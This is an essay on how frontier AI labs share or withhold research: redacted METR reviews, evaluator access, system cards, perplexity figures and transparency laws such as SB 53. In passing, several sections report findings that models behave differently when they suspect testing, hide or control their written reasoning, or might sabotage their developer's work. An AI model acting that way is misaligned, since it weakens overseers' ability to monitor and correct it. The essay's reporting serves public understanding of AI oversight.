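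The difference mattered because of Anthropic's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither acceleration nor trade secrets can easily explain why the public version left out the doubt, since competitors would have learned nothing from it about how to train a model. A wish to avoid alarm or careless summarising might explain the omission.

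But Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review, and it left these criticisms in. If it had mainly wanted to protect its reputation, we would expect it to have cut them. So the redactions in METR's reports seem to have protected research methods more than Anthropic's image. That would rule out reputation as the main motive, but not the wish to stay ahead of competitors.

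The headline figure is harder to interpret. Telling other companies that AI can double the pace of research gives them a reason to invest in the same thing, so a company with a very strict policy against acceleration would have hidden the figure too. Conjecture, for example, treated even its interest in a technique as secret. But investors might have liked the news, or Anthropic may have thought that the public needed to know. Anthropic had also promised METR a good deal of freedom.

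Byrne (2026) replied to White the same day, writing that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. He asked again for the report, to be provided in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

He is right that a committee of politicians won't train a competing model. But this request is a poor test of motive. A company worried about acceleration and one worried about profits could both share the report if they trusted the committee, and both would refuse if they expected a leak. If Anthropic agreed, that would at least show it wanted to keep the information from other developers and not from public scrutiny.

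### What evaluators may publish

The labs had been negotiating over such reports for some time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared revealing trade secrets.

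The companies were particularly worried that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and forbidding anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets but also prevent the people with the best access from comparing two labs directly.

Another source told Reuters that information about a model's risk can overlap with what a lab considers crucial intellectual property. The METR report is an example. To judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research, an evaluator has to see which research methods work and how well, which a competitor would also want to know.

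Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators disclose that it had made large cuts. According to the two sources, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

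A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions but could require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

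In the same announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for not telling the public everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The company had given a different reason in 2023, when it said it withheld capabilities research for fear of speeding up AI progress.

METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. In the November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures stop a company from making a report look more complete than it is, though they don't let anyone check the missing evidence.

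Earlier assessments were missing less information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger of AI agents acting without permission inside four companies. METR stated that, except where noted, the report left out no redacted information important to its conclusions. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

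The companies redacted evidence about how AI speeds up research more heavily than evidence that their own AI might act against them. The evidence about research is very useful for training a better model, while the evidence about AI acting against its company is embarrassing but not much use for training. The difference in redactions therefore suggests that the companies cared more about protecting useful methods than about hiding bad news. It is unclear whether they feared faster AI or stronger competitors.

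### Governments and espionage

Governments have come closer to restricting the export of AI models than the publishing of research. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, so a company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

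China also controls the export of some AI technology. In 2020 it expanded the list of technologies that companies need permission to transfer abroad, adding several that included methods for personalised recommendation. Chinese labs still published detailed papers on language models after that, as DeepSeek did in 2024.

Semafor reported that the Trump administration had told a few technology firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Companies that had not been briefed worried that they didn't know enough to take part. The secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about the reviews, but it doesn't prohibit labs from publishing their research.

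AI companies worry about spies. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models, and that only selected staff could learn about some new algorithms. A company that keeps algorithms from some of its own employees is unlikely to publish them. But OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had copied its product to compete with it, so the security and commercial reasons overlap even here.

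Neither OpenAI's GPT-4 report nor White's letter mentions foreign states or espionage in its explanation for leaving out particular details. The GPT-4 report refers only to safety in general, which could include threats from a hostile government. White was writing to a committee in an allied country and could easily have raised the danger of foreign theft, but instead cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers.

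## Whether safety and policy research was shared more

In the second half of the Charter's forecast, which people often leave out when they quote it, OpenAI expected that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. OpenAI did not promise to share more of it. But if the labs had also published less about safety, it would be hard to believe that safety was why they published less about their methods. They now publish much more about safety than they did in 2018, though they have been less willing to share research on how their products affect users and workers.

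### System cards and safety frameworks

No frontier lab published system cards in 2018. OpenAI included one in its GPT-4 report of March 2023, which left out the model's size and training method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is just as lopsided, with about one page on the model's data and training and about fifty pages on alignment and monitorability (how well people can tell what the model is doing, for instance by reading its reasoning).

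Those chapters cover whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. They also include results from two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. About eleven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as a website with a change log.

OpenAI published little about how it built the model and a lot about whether it is safe, which is close to what the Charter described. But a system card is weaker evidence than a research paper, because the developer chooses which tests to report and readers usually can't repeat them. A system card also helps sell the model, since a bank or hospital will want to know how a system behaves before buying it. A purely commercial lab might well publish the same mix of material.

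The labs have also started publishing safety frameworks, in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Outsiders can hold a company to what its framework says. METR, for example, could suggest that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold only because Anthropic had published the threshold.

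Some of the alignment findings that labs published in 2026 were unflattering to their own models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions several. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and that its newer models could do more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when asked to. These changes make it harder to catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning.

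### Counting safety papers

Counts of safety papers are patchy, and none runs from 2018 to 2026. An early count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. That is between two and three a month for the three companies combined. The paper also noted that some safety research may stay private for good reason, because publishing it would show attackers which defences they had to beat.

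Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition of safety research, which included bias, reliability and the behaviour of products already in use. They found that researchers at the five companies they studied had written or co-written 383 safety papers and 2,157 papers on other generative AI topics. Safety made up about 15% of the companies' papers and about 12% of those from the six universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did.

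A single percentage covering more than five years can't show whether the companies were sharing more safety research by the end of that period. The percentage would also rise if a lab withheld its other papers. If 15 of a lab's 100 papers were about safety, withholding 40 of the others would raise the share from 15% to 25%.

Strauss and colleagues were more worried about the choice of topics. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias came to depend on academics. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, copyright and false answers. They thought commercial incentives were one reason. A company has little to gain from a paper showing that its chatbot is addictive, particularly when it might be sued.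 Character.ai, for example, faced lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

Only 6% of the universities' papers covered the same areas, which seems to weaken the commercial explanation. But Strauss and colleagues also noted that only the companies can see how people use their models and what goes wrong. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot changes people's political views needs conversations that the company keeps private. Universities may therefore neglect these areas partly because the companies don't share their data.

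### Economic and policy research

Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2018 paper on malicious use, worked on policy at OpenAI for six years and left in October 2024. In a farewell essay, he said one reason was that he wanted more freedom to publish. He found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but they had become too tight for him.

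Brundage was describing policy research, which OpenAI had expected to become more important to share. He described the company's prominence as the obstacle. When OpenAI publishes a paper arguing for stricter rules, journalists and regulators treat it as the company's position, while few people notice such a paper from a small nonprofit. Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of hiding a particular result, and he also wanted to be more independent.

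WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

OpenAI disagreed. A spokesperson said the company had hired its first chief economist and widened the team's work, which covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the company putting AI into the world, should also build solutions and not only publish papers.

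Kwon's argument is a fair description of what a company is for, but it is a poor reason to withhold a finding. An estimate of how many office jobs AI will eliminate won't help a fraudster, a foreign laboratory or anyone trying to train a better model. If OpenAI held such estimates back, it was most likely because they would have embarrassed it or encouraged regulation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it held back. It had published unwelcome work before, including a 2023 study estimating that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In September 2025 it published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, co-written by Cunningham.

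### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published data about its models' capabilities and gave safety as the reason. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), disclosed how well 13 of the company's models could predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Labs had treated such figures as among their most sensitive secrets.

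The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next one. Suppose that was 50%. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69, and dropping the minus sign gives a loss of 0.69 for that word. Had the model given "chocolate" only 10%, the loss would have been 2.30. Averaging over all the tokens in a long text gives

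L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI used text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, so that the models could not have memorised it.

The table shows some of the figures. The last column converts each figure into the probability a model would assign to each correct token if that probability were the same for all of them.

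| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Seemingly small gains came with large changes in what the models could do. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wrote that GPT-4 was the first model to make productive use of written reasoning, and that transformative abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8. He expected more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI did not know what they would be and might not be testing for them.

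Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, with Tom Cunningham, who had moved there from OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken nearly seven years. OpenAI's unreleased model is about two and a half months away from 0.70 at the new rate.

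The cause of the acceleration is disputed. OpenAI attributed it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI doing some of the work. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the jump is catching up and may not continue. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI had admitted that it used only a small amount of test text.

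Pachocki wanted the labs to agree that each would not train a model past a certain loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a better method than reading the model's reasoning. Labs can't agree on such a limit without knowing how far along the others are. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

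A safety concern thus led OpenAI to disclose more about its capabilities, whereas people usually expect the Charter to have the opposite effect. The disclosure still fits the Charter's second half, because a proposed limit with supporting data counts as research on safety, policy and standards. It also fits the distinction Krakovna drew in 2016, since outsiders learn how much progress a lab has made but not how to reproduce it. OpenAI did not publish the models' size, their training compute or the methods behind the sudden improvement. Raschka praised the company's "rare transparency" but still wanted to see the loss plotted against compute.

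Someone mainly afraid of accelerating AI development might not have published the curve. Raschka took it as proof that pretraining still brings gains, and expected the big labs to keep investing in it. The curve also gave any lab that had lost faith in pretraining a reason to spend more on it. OpenAI must have either judged that coordination was worth this risk or not considered the risk.

OpenAI also benefited from the disclosure, because the curve showed customers and investors that the company was improving quickly and had a better model in reserve. Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The commercial cost was probably small, so the case shows that safety concerns can lead a lab to share something competitors want to know, but not that the lab would share something they could use.

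### Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and Anthropic did so four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called OpenAI's post valuable and said he was "responding in kind". According to 机器之心, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

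Kaplan published the data partly to argue against relying on loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. On Anthropic's combined scale of test results, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thought that developers could easily make their loss look worse without harming their products, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which he considered riskier.

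To support that last point, he released scores from an automated alignment audit of four models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The scores ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He called the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

Within two weeks, the two companies had published figures they had kept secret for years and were arguing about them in public, much as scientists do. OpenAI's disclosure made Anthropic's easier, since a lab gives away less by publishing its position once its main competitor has done so. In 2023, OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 may have made disclosure harder for Google.

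Anthropic's openness had limits. In a letter dated 4 December, the day Kaplan's article appeared, it refused to give a British parliamentary committee METR's full report. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspected that the unredacted report contained loss figures for Claude but had no inside information. If Calvin was right, Anthropic published in December some of what it had thought too sensitive to release in November, which suggests that it had been too cautious in November.

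### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A lab that shares safety research voluntarily can also stop, or share it late. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the report had not appeared, and Google had not said whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. A short model card followed in mid-April.

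Google and several other companies had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major new model more powerful than existing ones. Each report was to cover the model's dangerous capabilities, as far as the company could responsibly disclose them. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments let companies leave out details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". That exception covers the contents of a report, so it can hardly justify having no report on the day of release.

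OpenAI also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the tool's system card, and critics complained that Meta's safety report on Llama 4 was short and vague. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed the pressure to be first. That seems right, since a company that held back a report because its contents were dangerous would presumably have delayed the model too. Google had apparently done the tests but launched the product before it finished reporting the results.

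Three weeks is a short delay for scientific publishing, but it matters more for a system card. The card is meant to help people decide whether to use the model, and they start using it on the first day.

### What the law requires

California made some of these promises legally binding with SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, about 40 times the compute used to train Google's PaLM. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any significant changes within 30 days. When they release a new model above the compute threshold, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

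SB 53 allows developers to remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This is stricter than anything the labs had agreed to voluntarily. It should help readers tell whether information was withheld to protect trade secrets or to prevent harm, which they could not do with OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

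The rule covers only disclosures that SB 53 requires. The law does not require developers to disclose how they trained a model, how large it is or how much compute they used, so they can omit these details without giving a reason. The labs stopped publishing these details in 2023.

The European Union asks for more information, but much of it goes to regulators. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and give authorities technical documentation on request. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that sign must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most advanced models. They only have to publish summaries of these, and only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks.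 They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require them to explain each removal to the public.

California's SB 53 may also apply to fewer models than its drafters expected. 机器之心 reports that on the day Kaplan's article appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If that figure includes everything the law counts, such as later fine-tuning, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish reports on those models. Kaplan thought a developer might one day stay at the frontier without crossing the 10^26 threshold. Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower it to 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses serious risks.

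Much of what the labs share about safety is still voluntary. They were publishing system cards and frameworks at least two years before SB 53, so the law isn't why they started, though it will make it harder for the largest developers to stop. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish their loss curves, nor does any law require a company to release its economists' findings about jobs. A lab could meet its legal duties in California by publishing a framework and a summary of its risk assessments, while keeping nearly all of its alignment research to itself.
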